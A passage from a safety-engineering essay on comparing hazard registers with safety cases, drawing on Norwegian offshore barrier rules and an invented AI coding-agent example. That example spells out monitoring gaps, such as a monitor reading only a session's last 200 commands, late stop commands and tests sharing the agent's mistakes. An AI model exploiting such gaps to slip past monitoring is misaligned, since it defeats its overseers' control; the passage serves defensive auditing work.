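Other replies deal with drift. *ReSonAte* (2021), a method for assessing the risk of autonomous systems while they run, makes each barrier's probability of success depend on the current state of the system and its surroundings, so the diagram needn't stay fixed. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio of current to approved risk over time and treating a rising slope as a sign of drift. Both ideas should work for changes that somebody already measures, but neither would have revealed the change in the catalyst unless the catalyst was in the model.

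Direct comparisons of STPA and bow-tie analysis are few and small. *Comparison of STPA and Bow-tie Method Outcomes* (2019) applies both methods to an automated water-quality system for growing plants. The bow-tie had 22 prevention and 7 recovery barriers, while STPA produced 204 causal factors, which led to 94 countermeasures. These totals count different things, so they can't be used to compare how thorough the methods were. More relevant here, STPA identified several hazards with no visible connection to any barrier.

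*A Comparison of the Bow-Tie and STAMP Approaches* (Chatzimichailidou, Ward and colleagues, 2018) examines how instruments get left inside hospital patients after doctors insert a catheter into a large vein. The bow-tie helped show which activities keep the controls working and who is responsible for each. The STAMP analysis revealed safety constraints that the supervisor of the procedure didn't enforce. The researchers found it helpful to combine the two methods.

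This suggests using a register mainly to find missing controls, owners and maintenance tasks, and adding questions that the diagram doesn't cover. For every barrier, the analysts can ask what else happens when it acts, and whether that could disable another barrier. They can also sort the register by shared parts. If runtime monitoring, perception failover and emergency braking all get the aircraft's position from one camera, a misaligned camera could defeat all three. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would then make the aircraft look much safer than it is.

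### Bow-ties for AI systems

Two works from 2025 and 2026 apply bow-ties to AI, though neither contains a register that an auditor could use directly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a brief example in a survey of methods. The top event is that humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The threats are unexpected new capabilities, rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment. The prevention barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), limits on computing power and tools for interpreting the model. The recovery barriers are internationally coordinated shutdown, human oversight and a planned response to incidents.

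Most of these would fail the CCPS rule as written. Red teaming and interpretability tools may detect a problem, but someone still has to decide what to do and act. A complete barrier might be "withhold the model if red teaming finds that it evades monitoring", with a named person who makes the decision and a technical block on release. Human oversight is oddly placed on the right of the diagram, because the top event is that humans have already lost effective control. An auditor would also want to check that an agreement on international shutdown exists before recording it as anything other than "not in place". The illustration is only meant to explain the method, but a developer who copied it into a register would be mixing hoped-for measures with working controls.

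*The Perils of Agency* (2026) is closer to daily practice. The researchers interviewed developers of agentic AI products and had them fill in bow-ties for their own systems. Each developer chose a risk, placed it in the centre and listed its causes. The interviewer then asked which preventive controls, technical or otherwise, the developer had applied against each cause, before moving on to the consequences.

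Asking people which controls they have applied, rather than which ones the documents require, is a good way to find controls that a safety case doesn't credit. The way risks were selected is less suitable for an audit, because the developers had to choose a risk they had already tried to mitigate. A team building a reference list this way should also ask for a bow-tie on a risk that nobody has tried to mitigate yet, even if it shows no barriers.

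## Using Norwegian offshore barrier management as the reference

Norway's rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to define the equipment, people and actions that each barrier depends on, and to give them performance requirements that somebody can check. A bow-tie register, by contrast, can list an alarm but leave out the person who must answer it. The Norwegian approach is therefore a good reference for a safety case that covers the technology thoroughly but barely mentions the staff.

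### Which documents are binding

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), sets its binding rule on barriers in Section 5 of the Management Regulations, which appears with its guidelines in Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*. Companies must have barriers that can identify dangerous conditions, make accidents less likely to occur or develop, and limit the harm. If a company needs several barriers, they must be sufficiently independent. According to the guidelines, this means a single fault shouldn't be able to disable more than one important barrier. Staff must know what each barrier is for, how it must perform, and which barriers are out of action or weakened. The company must repair those barriers or compensate for them.

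Section 5 sets no response times or failure rates. Havtil's *What characterises the regulations* explains that most of the rules set goals and leave each company to plan how to meet them, so that new technology doesn't make the rules obsolete. Each company chooses its own figures, often from industry standards, so an auditor who finds a two-minute limit should ask where it came from.

PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), the "barrier memorandum", explains how the regulator understands Section 5. It isn't part of the regulations and adds no requirements. PSA first wrote it because companies differed considerably in how they understood the rules. PSA revised it for this third edition after audits showed that companies had paid much less attention to the people in their barriers than to the equipment.

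Havtil doesn't appear to have replaced the memorandum since. It updates the regulations every year, but Section 5 last changed in January 2015. Havtil's *How to reduce the risk of errors when handling maritime incidents* introduces a newer report, which offers a framework for systems such as ballast and positioning, where audits have repeatedly found breaches of the rules.

### From a gas leak to one person's task

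The memorandum describes a chain with five links:

- **Hazard and accident situations** are events that a site must be able to handle, such as a gas leak among the process equipment.
- **Barrier functions** are what has to happen in that situation, such as preventing ignition.
- **Barrier elements** carry out the function. Technical elements are equipment, organisational elements are people with defined roles and skills, and operational elements are the actions those people must take.
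- **Performance requirements** define how well the elements must work, in a form that somebody can verify.
- **Performance-influencing factors** are conditions that help or hinder an element, such as workload, weather and maintenance.

PSA condenses the three kinds of element into one question: "Who does what with which equipment?"

In the memorandum's example, gas detection automatically disconnects possible ignition sources and shuts down production. The control room operator can then open valves that release the remaining gas to the flare. This pressure relief strictly belongs to a neighbouring function, shortening the leak, but it also leaves less gas to ignite. The requirements below come from Hauge and Øien's *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2016), a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. Their two-minute limit is for a manual emergency shutdown,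 but the table applies it to pressure relief.

| What has to happen | Equipment | Person | Action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the gas | Gas detectors | None | None | Respond within 4 seconds |
| Disconnect ignition sources | Detection logic, breakers | None | None | Temporary equipment that could ignite gas shuts down too |
| Release the remaining gas | Control panel, relief valves, flare | Control room operator | Start pressure relief | Start within 2 minutes of confirmed gas |
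| Alert the manager in charge | Phone or radio | Control room operator | Report the leak | Report within 1 minute of confirmation |

An auditor should be able to use the third row to find the names of the operator currently on shift and the person who takes over when that operator leaves the room.

Suppose the operator thinks pressure relief needs the manager's permission, and waits six minutes for it. The detectors responded in time, the breakers worked and the valves passed their last test, so every equipment indicator looks normal. As with the command to stop a coding agent, the indicator should come from drills, and it should be the share in which the operator starts pressure relief within two minutes of confirmed gas.

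The automatic rows depend on people too. If a crew brings a temporary generator on board, somebody has to connect it to the shutdown system and test the connection before starting the generator. Under the memorandum's definitions, the test isn't part of the barrier because nobody performs it during a leak. It still belongs on the reference list, like a degradation control in a bow-tie.

### Requirements for people

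PSA divides performance requirements into three kinds, all of which can apply to people as well as machines. Functionality is the effect an element has on the course of events, which for a person depends on skill and training. Integrity is whether the element is in place when needed, so it covers staffing and how long a team takes to assemble. Robustness is the ability to cope when circumstances differ from the plan. An organisation can improve this by training deputies for key roles.

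Hauge and Øien found many existing requirements for equipment but few for people. If a company can't measure a person's performance directly, they suggest that the company set requirements for the factors that influence it, such as training or workload. This is a reasonable stopgap, but PSA warns that attending a course doesn't always make someone competent, and the pilots at Überlingen had also completed their course.

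A reference list also has to separate a barrier's past performance from its present condition. An operator may have met the two-minute limit in every drill this year but be ill tonight, with no deputy on board. Hauge and Øien therefore treat missing staff and overdue drills as information about the barrier's current condition, and drill results as evidence about whether it meets its requirement. The list needs both, because a safety case could easily cite drill results but omit the roster.

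Hauge and Øien also observe that a few roles, especially control room operators, often have tasks in many barrier functions. In the gas leak, the same person may have to start pressure relief, call the manager and sound the general alarm within a couple of minutes. Each task may look easy in its own row of the register, but sorting the rows by person shows who has to do several things at once and which barriers would all be weakened if that person were exhausted or absent.

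### Differences in terminology

The Norwegian definition of a barrier is narrower than that of a control. The PSA distinguishes barriers, which deal with things that have already started to go wrong, from "safe and robust solutions", which keep the site in normal operation. A strong pipe that is unlikely to leak is a safe solution, while a gas detector is a barrier. A reference list of only barriers would leave out the pipe, so analysts should add the controls that keep normal operation safe. Section 4 of the same regulations covers these.

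SINTEF and the regulator also use "operational element" differently. For the regulator, it is the operator's action, and a procedure can never be a barrier element. Hauge and Øien use the term for a written procedure that someone needs while acting, such as a checklist for starting up an undersea well. The simplest solution is to give the role, the action and any essential checklist a column each. Analysts can then use either definition, as long as nobody compares counts of "operational elements" between registers that define the term differently.

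### Using the chain on another system

The same chain can show whether the safety case for the cone-finding function leaves out people. For each function, the auditor checks whether the argument names the people and actions it relies on, as well as the equipment, and whether anyone measures their performance. The entries below are invented.

| Function | Element | Does the argument mention it? | Does anyone measure its performance? |
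|---|---|---|---|
| The driver takes over if the camera fails | Camera self-test and warning sound | Yes | Yes |
| The driver takes over if the camera fails | A driver who is watching the road | Yes, as an assumption | No |
| The driver takes over if the camera fails | Taking the wheel within 8 seconds | Yes | Only in a simulator before launch |
| The carmaker disables the function after a serious fault | Remote switch in every car | Yes | Yes |
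| The carmaker disables the function after a serious fault | An engineer on duty with authority to use the switch | No | No |
| The carmaker disables the function after a serious fault | Using it within an hour of confirming the fault | No | No |

The argument contains a claim about each function, and each function has an indicator, so an auditor who compared only functions would find nothing wrong. At the level of elements, there are two monitoring gaps, because nobody measures drivers' attention or reactions on the road. The argument also omits the engineer and the one-hour limit. If the fault appears on a Saturday night, the switch may work while nobody allowed to use it is on duty.

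The next step is to ask what could make each person slower or less willing to act. Disabling a function that customers have paid for will bring complaints, so the engineer may hesitate. That pressure should go on the list as an influencing factor, with an indicator such as the time from confirmed fault to decision in an exercise.

### What depends on offshore conditions

The question of who does what with which equipment is easy to apply to other systems, and so is the rule that staff must know which barriers are weakened. Other parts of the approach depend on conditions that many systems lack.

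An offshore company chooses and trains its crews and can order a drill, but a carmaker can't do this with its customers. The carmaker can measure how quickly drivers take over in ordinary use, but if the results are poor, it will probably have to change the car.

People can also be too slow to serve as barrier elements. An operator may be able to start pressure relief within two minutes, but none could intervene in the half second it takes a late cone message to cause damage. The reference list therefore needs an automatic control, together with the people who design, test and update it.

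Offshore operators also have many similar valves, which they test repeatedly. Software is harder to judge from test counts. An update can change how a component behaves, which may make last month's results irrelevant. Ten thousand cars running the same faulty version may all fail in the same situation, so they don't provide ten thousand independent tests.

Hauge and Øien warn that, even offshore, working downwards from functions can overlook some of them. They recommend a second check that starts from the elements, for example by comparing them with existing standards. They also report that the industry seemed to have no single coordinated activity for identifying barriers, and that many barriers had come from standards and standard designs. If the engineers behind a safety case used the same standards, a Norwegian register may be less independent of that safety case than it appears.

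### What the test data show

Norway's regulator runs an annual survey of offshore risk called RNNP, for which companies report the results of routine tests on selected safety equipment. These are some of the 2025 results from Havtil (2026). The failure rates are averages in which every installation counts equally.

| Equipment | Average failure rate | Industry norm | Installations above the norm |
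|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Blowdown valves, which relieve pressure | 1.4% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Deluge valves, which release water on a fire | 1.2% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing test | 1.3% | 1% | 6 of 70 |
| Riser shutdown valves, leak test | 1.6% | 1% | 3 of 68 |

Detectors do well on average, but several kinds of valve miss the norm. The last column needs more care because installations that tested blowdown valves ran an average of 50 tests each, and one failure in 50 is a rate of 2%. If every valve failed exactly 1% of the time and every installation ran 50 tests, about 26 of the 65 would exceed the norm by chance. The figure of 20 is therefore weak evidence of how many installations have a real problem. The long-term figures are more worrying, because chance matters less over many years. From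 2005 to 2025, 43 installations had an average failure rate for blowdown valves above the norm.

Some requirements are too strict for one site to verify quickly. Hauge and Øien give the example of a blowdown valve that must fail less than once in 200 attempts. To show this with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 600 consecutive tests without a failure, which would take 12 years at 50 tests a year. Hauge and Øien advise pooling results from all comparable valves, which is sensible if the valves really are comparable.

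Havtil's table of barrier tests lists only technical equipment. It has no line for how quickly operators start pressure relief or for disconnecting ignition sources, even though "prevent ignition" is one of the barrier functions the survey concentrates on. An auditor who used the published table as a reference list would miss both.

RNNP includes a questionnaire, which 6,349 offshore workers completed in 2025. It covers topics such as safety climate and sleep, so it can provide information about influencing factors, but it doesn't test whether anyone can carry out a particular task.

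The maintenance figures show why general measures can mislead. The total backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the backlog for safety-critical equipment fell somewhat. Even so, several installations didn't complete safety-critical maintenance on their own schedules. Maintenance is still worth tracking because Havtil reported in its results for 2024 that offshore installations with a growing amount of identified repair work had more incidents than expected. This is a correlation, and poor site management might cause both problems.

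It is harder to tell whether the Norwegian rules have prevented accidents. Near misses with the potential for a major accident fell from a peak of 120 in 2002 to 32 in 2025, not counting helicopter incidents. The Management Regulations have included a general requirement for barriers since 2002, so the timing is consistent with an effect, but equipment, company practices and much else changed over the same period. Most of the decline had also happened by 2013, and the number has been roughly stable since then.

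### Goliat and Songa Endurance

Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) investigated how well PSA supervised the industry, mainly from 2013 to 2017. One of its four cases was Eni's oil platform Goliat. PSA repeatedly found breaches there between 2012 and 2017, including poor control of ignition sources. When PSA allowed the platform to start up in January 2016, it made control of ignition sources a condition. Eni reported that it had corrected the serious breaches, but it had not. PSA ordered production to stop only in autumn 2017, after about a year and a half of operation. The inspection that led to the order followed a report of concern about the electrical system.

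Many of Hauge and Øien's examples come from barrier work at Goliat. One is a panel that marks each safety-critical component green, yellow or red, and that at first covered only equipment. Goliat therefore had an unusually well-documented barrier system, but it started up without adequate control of ignition sources. Hauge and Øien point out that the information on such a panel can't be better than the data that go into it.

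An auditor who uses a barrier register as a reference should separate barriers that the company reports as working from those that someone independent has checked on site. Otherwise the register may appear to support a claim in the safety case when both rest on the same unverified report.

Some causes affect several barriers, as in the serious well-control incident in 2016 on Songa Endurance, a drilling rig working for Equinor. According to the Office of the Auditor General, this was one of five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 with many of the same underlying causes. After incidents in 2010 and 2012, and again in 2016, PSA ordered Equinor to examine why its earlier measures hadn't worked. Equinor's own investigation of the 2016 incident found that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety.

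The Norwegian chain has a place for a cause like this among the influencing factors, while a register that lists only valves and crews has no obvious place for it. A possible reference item is "the company carries out the lessons from earlier incidents". Its indicator could be the share of corrective measures that someone outside the responsible department has verified on site by the agreed date.

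The Auditor General chose the four cases for their risk and significance, so they don't show how common such failures are. It also assessed the regulator, not the method of analysing barriers, and found that PSA generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well. But the investigation does show that a serious breach can last for years despite a demanding rule and a detailed register.

### Cybersecurity, a class of hazard that many registers lacked

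Section 5 applies to every kind of accident, including those caused by cyberattacks, and PSA's memorandum says its principles are equally relevant to cybersecurity. But Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025), in *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, report that the petroleum industry had concentrated on traditional safety hazards, with only a few, very different attempts to include cyberattacks. Their earlier literature review found no definition of a cybersecurity barrier, so they wrote one that covers measures to detect abnormal conditions, stop them from developing into a cyberattack, and limit the damage.

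A safety case could therefore have agreed fully with a register from this industry even if neither mentioned an attack. Leaving out attacks would also have made the existing entries look safer than they were. If gas detection, disconnection of ignition sources and pressure relief share a control system, an intruder might disable all three.

To fill the gap, Øien and colleagues start from cybersecurity standards and sort each requirement into normal operation, barriers or influencing factors. Checking a memory stick for malware before use is part of normal operation, software that detects and blocks malware is a barrier, and testing that software is an influencing factor. They classify 34 of the 87 requirements in one part of the standard IEC 62443 as barrier-related, and 28 of 51 in another. Companies still have to meet the other requirements under a separate rule. A reference list should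 include those too, because a safety case may depend on the memory-stick check without mentioning it.

Øien and colleagues also show how to turn a barrier into an indicator. In a simplified example, backups must be 90% reliable, and staff check ten from the past two weeks. One failure or none gives a green light, two to four give yellow, and five or more give red. If each backup succeeds or fails independently, a system that is 90% reliable will show yellow or red in about 26% of checks, while one that is 80% reliable will show green in about 38%. The light is a useful prompt to investigate, but an operator should also keep a longer record.

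The new method may also be incomplete, because Øien and colleagues assume that the standards contain all the relevant barriers. They advise companies to add any that are missing. They consider starting from attack scenarios instead, but then the list can be only as complete as the scenarios. Before relying on any established register, a reviewer should therefore ask which broad causes its compilers considered, such as equipment failure, human error, extreme weather and deliberate attack. The reviewer needs another source for any cause they did not consider, even if the register contains many years of test data.

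## Matching the two lists and classifying the differences

A reference list and a safety case usually describe the same system in different terms. An STPA list contains commands that come too late, a barrier register contains valves and crews, and the safety case's argument contains claims such as "monitoring is effective". Someone has to decide which entries refer to the same thing, and a careless decision can hide an omission that the analysts found.

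Matching is difficult even when both lists contain only hazards. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns drivers of a likely collision and brakes if they don't respond. One researcher had already applied STPA to it and found 22 hazards. A second, who didn't review those results, found 21 using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst considers how each part might fail. The first researcher then matched the lists, and the second reviewed the matches and added one.

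Some of the matching decisions look doubtful. One STPA hazard is incorrect input from the object detection system, for instance because a camera or radar malfunctions. One FMEA hazard is "erroneous radar and camera". The two hazards seem to be the same, but the published table lists each as missing from the other analysis. The table also pairs a missing signal to apply the brakes with frequent restarts of the system, which is a loose match at best.

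### One control and one way it can fail

The two lists are easier to match if both are first rewritten in the same unit. A good unit is a control and one way it can fail, such as a stop command that takes effect too late. Indicators need this much detail anyway. For instance, Denney and Pai can count their aircraft's failed disengagements only if they define precisely what counts as a failed disengagement.

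| Original entry | Control | Way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| STPA: the oversight team stops the agent too late | Stop command | Takes effect after the agent's code is in service |
| Assumption: repair workshops report camera changes | Workshop's report | A workshop changes a camera and tells nobody |
| Hazard: the car steers by an old cone position | None yet | Nothing rejects a position that is too old |
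| Claim in the argument: the monitor reads every session | Session monitor | Skips a session |

The control for an assumption is whoever or whatever keeps it true. If a hazard has no control, the entry should describe the control that is missing.

The entries also have to be at a similar level of detail. Hauge and Øien break down the function "prevent hydrocarbon leak" until they reach tasks such as injecting methanol from the control room. That task depends on an operator, a button on a screen and valves in the plant.

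Researchers who compare usability evaluation methods have had the same difficulty. In *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson found that existing ways of matching predicted problems to actual ones lacked rigour, and proposed writing up the problems in a fixed structure. An analyst who does this with hazards should keep the original wording beside the new entry, because an analyst can easily borrow phrases from the safety argument while rewriting and create a false match.

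The analysts can then remove entries that repeat both the control and the failure, but they should keep entries with the same control and different failures. Sulaman and colleagues' STPA has a single hazard for signals from the vehicle's sensors that are missing, wrong or late. The table matches it to two FMEA hazards, both about wrong calculations, so the FMEA appears to cover late signals too. The FMEA has a separate hazard for poor communications performance, but the table lists it as absent from the STPA, even though the STPA gives delayed communication as a cause of most of its hazards. With a separate line for each failure, the researchers would probably have noticed both problems.

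### Matching in both directions

The matcher searches the whole argument for each reference item, including elements that no indicator could monitor. An element matches if it concerns the same control and would be false if the control failed in the way described. A defeater matches if it describes that failure. For example, the claim "the stop command ends the agent's session" doesn't match the item about a late stop, because the claim stays true even if the command ends the session an hour too late.

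The matcher then works backwards, looking for each element of the argument on the reference list. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook recommends tracing in both directions for software, because this reveals design elements missing from the code and code that no design element calls for. The project team then has to discuss these "orphans". NASA also requires project managers to trace software requirements to hazards and back, along with the related controls, conditions and events. In a comparison with a safety case, the backward pass finds elements that appear only in the argument, as well as claims that have matched suspiciously many items.

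Finally, the matcher puts the unmatched entries from both lists side by side. This is a quick way to find pairs such as the faulty camera and radar.

Another person matching the same two lists might get a different result. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and match the problems they found, first alone and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems. Individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. In a second experiment, published as *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), 52 novices matched one set of problems using four techniques. The technique affected how many problems they grouped together, how many they left as unique, and which ones they matched. Safety analysts face much the same task, though they may well be more consistent than novices.

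A second person should therefore match a sample without seeing the first person's answers. Reviewing finished matches, as Sulaman and colleagues did, is quicker but makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake. The sample should include both matches and non-matches, and it shouldn't be too small, because if 3 of 18 matches are wrong, a random sample of 6 has a 27% chance of containing none of them. It is simpler to have the second person match every item in a list of 30, and to use sampling only for lists of several hundred.

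The two people should discuss their disagreements only after both have finished. In Hornbæk and Frøkjær's study, agreement seemed to improve when people matched in teams after matching alone. But Hornbæk and Frøkjær don't assume that a single correct matching exists, so the two people should record the reason for every decision. For a match, they should name the element and explain why the failure would make it false. For a non-match, they should name the closest element and explain why it isn't close enough. A reviewer who disagrees can then change one decision without repeating the whole exercise.

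### Matching by software

Software can speed up the search, but its mistakes are hard to notice. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that has several language models carry out an STPA and then compares their results. At first the tool matched only identical identifiers, so it reported 100% disagreement when the models used different names for the same controllers.

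The current version compares the words in two entries. It drops common words such as "too", divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both entries, and accepts pairs that score above 0.4. It found far fewer matches than a method that uses numerical representations of each sentence's meaning, with a difference of 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints.

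More matches aren't necessarily better, though. "Reviewer stops agent too late" and "reviewer stops agent too early" share three of five words and score 0.6, so the tool would match two opposite failures. A method based on meaning might also match them, because the sentences are about nearly the same thing.

A false match is worse than a missed one, because a missed match appears as an omission, which somebody will look at and correct, while a false match removes the item from the list of problems. It is therefore safer to have the software suggest the closest few elements for each item and let people decide whether any of them match.

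### The five outcomes

After matching, each entry has one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | On the reference list? | In the argument? | Does an indicator track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched and monitored | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring gap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omission | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Outside the declared scope | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Present only in the argument | No | Yes | Possibly |

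The analysts can then calculate:

reference coverage = in-scope reference items with at least one indicator ÷ all in-scope reference items

An omission occasionally has an indicator, as with the runway markings, which ground crew recorded in a cleaning log. It then counts towards reference coverage but stays on the list of omissions because the argument doesn't mention it.

### An invented example

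Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes and runs code for its engineers. The agent's safety case has 20 monitorable elements, 18 of which have indicators. Independent analysts produce a reference list of 30 items, 4 of which are out of scope. To keep the arithmetic simple, each match pairs one element with one item.

| Outcome | Argument elements | Reference items |
|---|---|---|
| Matched and monitored | 16 | 16 |
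| Monitoring gap | 2 | 2 |
| Omission | 0 | 8 |
| Outside the declared scope | 0 | 4 |
| Present only in the argument | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |

argument coverage = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%

reference coverage = 16 ÷ 26 ≈ 62%

The two monitoring gaps arise because the argument includes the claims that engineers read the agent's code before approving it and that staff report strange behaviour, but nobody measures whether either happens.

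None of the eight omissions has an indicator. The first seven adapt findings by Carlucci and colleagues.

| Control | Way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Stop command | Takes effect after the agent's code is in service |
| Session monitor | Still has the settings for the previous model |
| Monitor's risk score | Reaches the code reviewer after the code is in service |
| Exceptions to the sandbox rules | Stay open after the task that needed them |
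| List of commands the agent may run without approval | Has no owner, so nobody removes old entries |
| Tests of the agent's code | Contain the same mistake as the code, because the agent wrote both |
| Independent code review | The reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and only confirms it |
| Keeping passwords for live systems off test computers | Someone leaves one on a computer that the agent uses |

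Several of these can occur while all 18 indicators look normal. For example, the old model worked in short sessions, so the company set the monitor to read the last 200 commands of each one. The new model often runs 2,000 commands in a session. The monitor still reads part of every session, so the indicator for unread sessions stays at zero, but nobody sees the first 1,800 commands.

The late risk score arises even though both controls, the engineer's approval and the monitor, do what the argument claims. An engineer approves a change at 14:20 and it goes into service. The agent's session ends at 15:00, and at 15:10 the monitor gives the session a high risk score. The company's indicators count sessions without a score and changes without an approval, and both stay at zero. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the decision to accept code should draw on four sources, including the monitor's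 score, but that reviewers may have to decide without the score if monitoring starts only after the session.

The agent reads the date 3/4 as 3 April when the company means 4 March. It writes a test with the same mistake, so the code passes. In March, somebody added a command to the list of permitted commands so that the agent could copy files to a new server. The copying took a weekend, but in November the agent can still use the command without asking anyone.

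### Justifying an out-of-scope label

The easiest way to improve the result is to label omissions out of scope. If a manager moved four of the eight omissions out of scope, reference coverage would rise from 62% to 73% (16 of 22). Moving all eight would raise it to 89%, almost the same as argument coverage.

Each label therefore needs its own justification, which should quote the part of the scope plan that excludes the item and name whoever deals with it instead. Tetteh and colleagues' tool similarly requires a language model filling in the table of unsafe control actions to give an explicit reason whenever it marks a cell "not applicable".

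STPA and the *Hazard Identification guidance note* (2025) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, both advise against dropping an item because a control already exists. NOPSEMA also asks companies to consider every operating mode, so the fact that an item occurs only during maintenance doesn't justify dropping it unless the plan excludes maintenance.

In the invented example, the plan covers only the company's own use of the agent and leaves physical damage and deliberate acts by staff to other assessments. This excludes four items: misuse by customers, a data centre fire, a data centre flood, and an engineer who leaks code on purpose. The safety team also wanted to exclude the password on the test computer because test computers hold no customer data. But the plan covers every computer where the agent can run commands, so the item stays in scope and counts as an omission.

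When a label is correct under the plan but the plan itself is wrong, the analysts should keep the label, so that the count still follows the plan, and object to the plan separately.

### Items found only in the argument

An element that appears only in the argument may show that the reference is incomplete. Of Sulaman and colleagues' two lists, for example, only the FMEA includes an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device. Anyone using the STPA as a reference would have good reason to ask whether its analyst had considered attackers at all.

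Other explanations are possible, and the two elements in the invented example have different ones. The first element is the claim that the company can restore its code from backups. Restoring from backups is a real control, which the reference analysts missed because they asked how to prevent harm and hardly considered how to undo it. They should go back and look for other recovery controls, and mark any they add as later additions.

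The second is the claim that the agent can't send e-mail. The company removed the agent's e-mail software a year ago, and the claim's indicator, the number of e-mails sent, has been zero ever since. The lists differ here because the argument is out of date. The reference analysts studied the current system and were right not to list a control on the removed software.

Neither element belongs in the calculation of reference coverage. Adding both would raise it to 18 of 28, or 64%. Adding monitored elements from the argument always raises the score unless it is already 100%, because each one has an indicator. Such elements are more useful as a sign of how much [both lists may have missed](#), which has to be estimated separately.

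### How the percentage can mislead

Suppose the company monitors the claim "operators are competent" by tracking the share of engineers who have passed an annual course. A generous matcher could argue that competent people close old exceptions, maintain the list of commands, review code independently and don't leave passwords on test computers. Four omissions would then count as matched and monitored, and reference coverage would rise to 77%.

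But all the engineers could pass the course and one of them could still leave a password on a test computer. Hauge and Øien treat competence and training as influences on a barrier's performance, not as parts of the barrier, which is a good reason not to match a claim about training to specific tasks. The problem is probably common, because safety arguments tend to stay too abstract, as Gleirscher and Carlan observe in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017). A simple precaution is to count the items matched to each claim and re-examine any claim with more than two or three.

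The percentage also depends on how finely the analysts divide the list:

| Change to the invented example | Items with an indicator | Reference coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 26 | 62% |
| Split one monitored item into six, one for each office | 21 of 31 | 68% |
| Split the late stop into four, one for each cause of delay | 16 of 29 | 55% |
| Merge the exceptions, command list and passwords into "poor control of access" | 16 of 24 | 67% |

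The company is equally safe in all four rows. Using one unit throughout reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people can still disagree about whether two failures are different.

The same effect appears in a real comparison by Sulaman and colleagues. Two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 13 of the 21 FMEA hazards have a match (62%), but only 11 of the 22 STPA hazards do (50%). The paper reports 13 shared hazards and 9 found only by STPA, although its table shows 11 STPA hazards without a match.

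Another weakness is that reference coverage counts every item equally. If the company dealt with every omission except the late stop, its coverage would be 23 in 26, or 88%, but it still couldn't stop a harmful agent in time. If it dealt only with the late stop, coverage would be 65%, although that might well be the more important improvement.

Weighting the items by estimated risk can make this worse. In the FMEA, each hazard's score is the product of its ratings for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and can range from 1 to 125. The attacker has the highest rating for severity but the lowest for probability, so it scores only 15, the lowest of all 21 hazards. Sulaman and colleagues use this case to show that the scores can mislead.

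### List the omissions before any percentage

The report on the comparison should therefore list the omissions first, starting with those that could do the most harm. For each one, it should give the control, how it can fail, the worst plausible result and the closest claim in the argument. For the late stop, the closest claim is that the command ends the agent's session, which is true but sets no time limit. A manager can understand that entry and [decide what to change](#) without knowing the coverage calculation.

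The monitoring gaps come next, then the out-of-scope items with their justifications, and then the elements found only in the argument. The percentages can go at the end, with the counts used to calculate them and the number of items the scope plan excluded. It is also worth reporting how often the two matchers disagreed and how much reference coverage would change if every disputed match were decided the other way.

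These figures are useful for tracking one system over time, provided the analysts keep the same list and matching rules. They are a poor way to compare two companies. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly produce different sets of hazards from the same sources, so one company could score higher only because its analysts wrote a shorter list.

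## Deciding what to change and writing the missing indicators

Adding an indicator is usually the wrong first response to an omission, even though it is the quickest. In the invented coding-agent example, adding indicators for all eight omissions would raise reference coverage from 62% to 92% (24 of 26) without changing the agent or its controls. The company would have a record of how late the stop command comes, but the command would still come too late.

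It is better to work in this order:

1. Decide whether the system is safe enough to keep operating, and restrict it if not.
2. Decide whether the design or the procedures have to change.
3. Revise the argument so that it describes the system as it now is.
4. Add an indicator if the revised argument relies on something that could change in operation.

### A precedent in nuclear safety

FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces a US rule that requires a similar order of steps from contractors that run certain Department of Energy nuclear facilities. A contractor that learns its safety analysis may be inadequate must put or keep the facility in a safe condition. It must also notify the department, determine whether the problem is an "unreviewed safety question", and submit a safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions, but these duties do not include starting to measure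 the problem.

Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022), unreviewed safety questions include the possibility of a type of accident that the facility's safety analysis never evaluated, which is much like an omission from a safety case. The department treats the contractor's interim evaluation as part of the facility's safety basis until the full analysis incorporates it. A company could do something similar by attaching a dated note to its safety case on the day it confirms an omission, so that nobody relies on the old argument in the months before a revision.

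Confirming an omission can take time. Sandia, a US national laboratory, has a separate process for new information that might reveal a problem. Staff consider the information's source, the possible consequences and how often an accident might occur. If the information isn't ready to act on within ten calendar days, the facility's manager has to tell the safety department and help settle the matter. A similar deadline would also suit uncertain items on a reference list.

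EFCOG, a group of contractors at these sites, concludes that nobody should treat a contractor's use of the process as poor performance. It also lists concerns about how long "justifications for continued operation" last. A company that keeps operating with a known omission should set an expiry date for its permission to do so.

### Applying the order to the late stop

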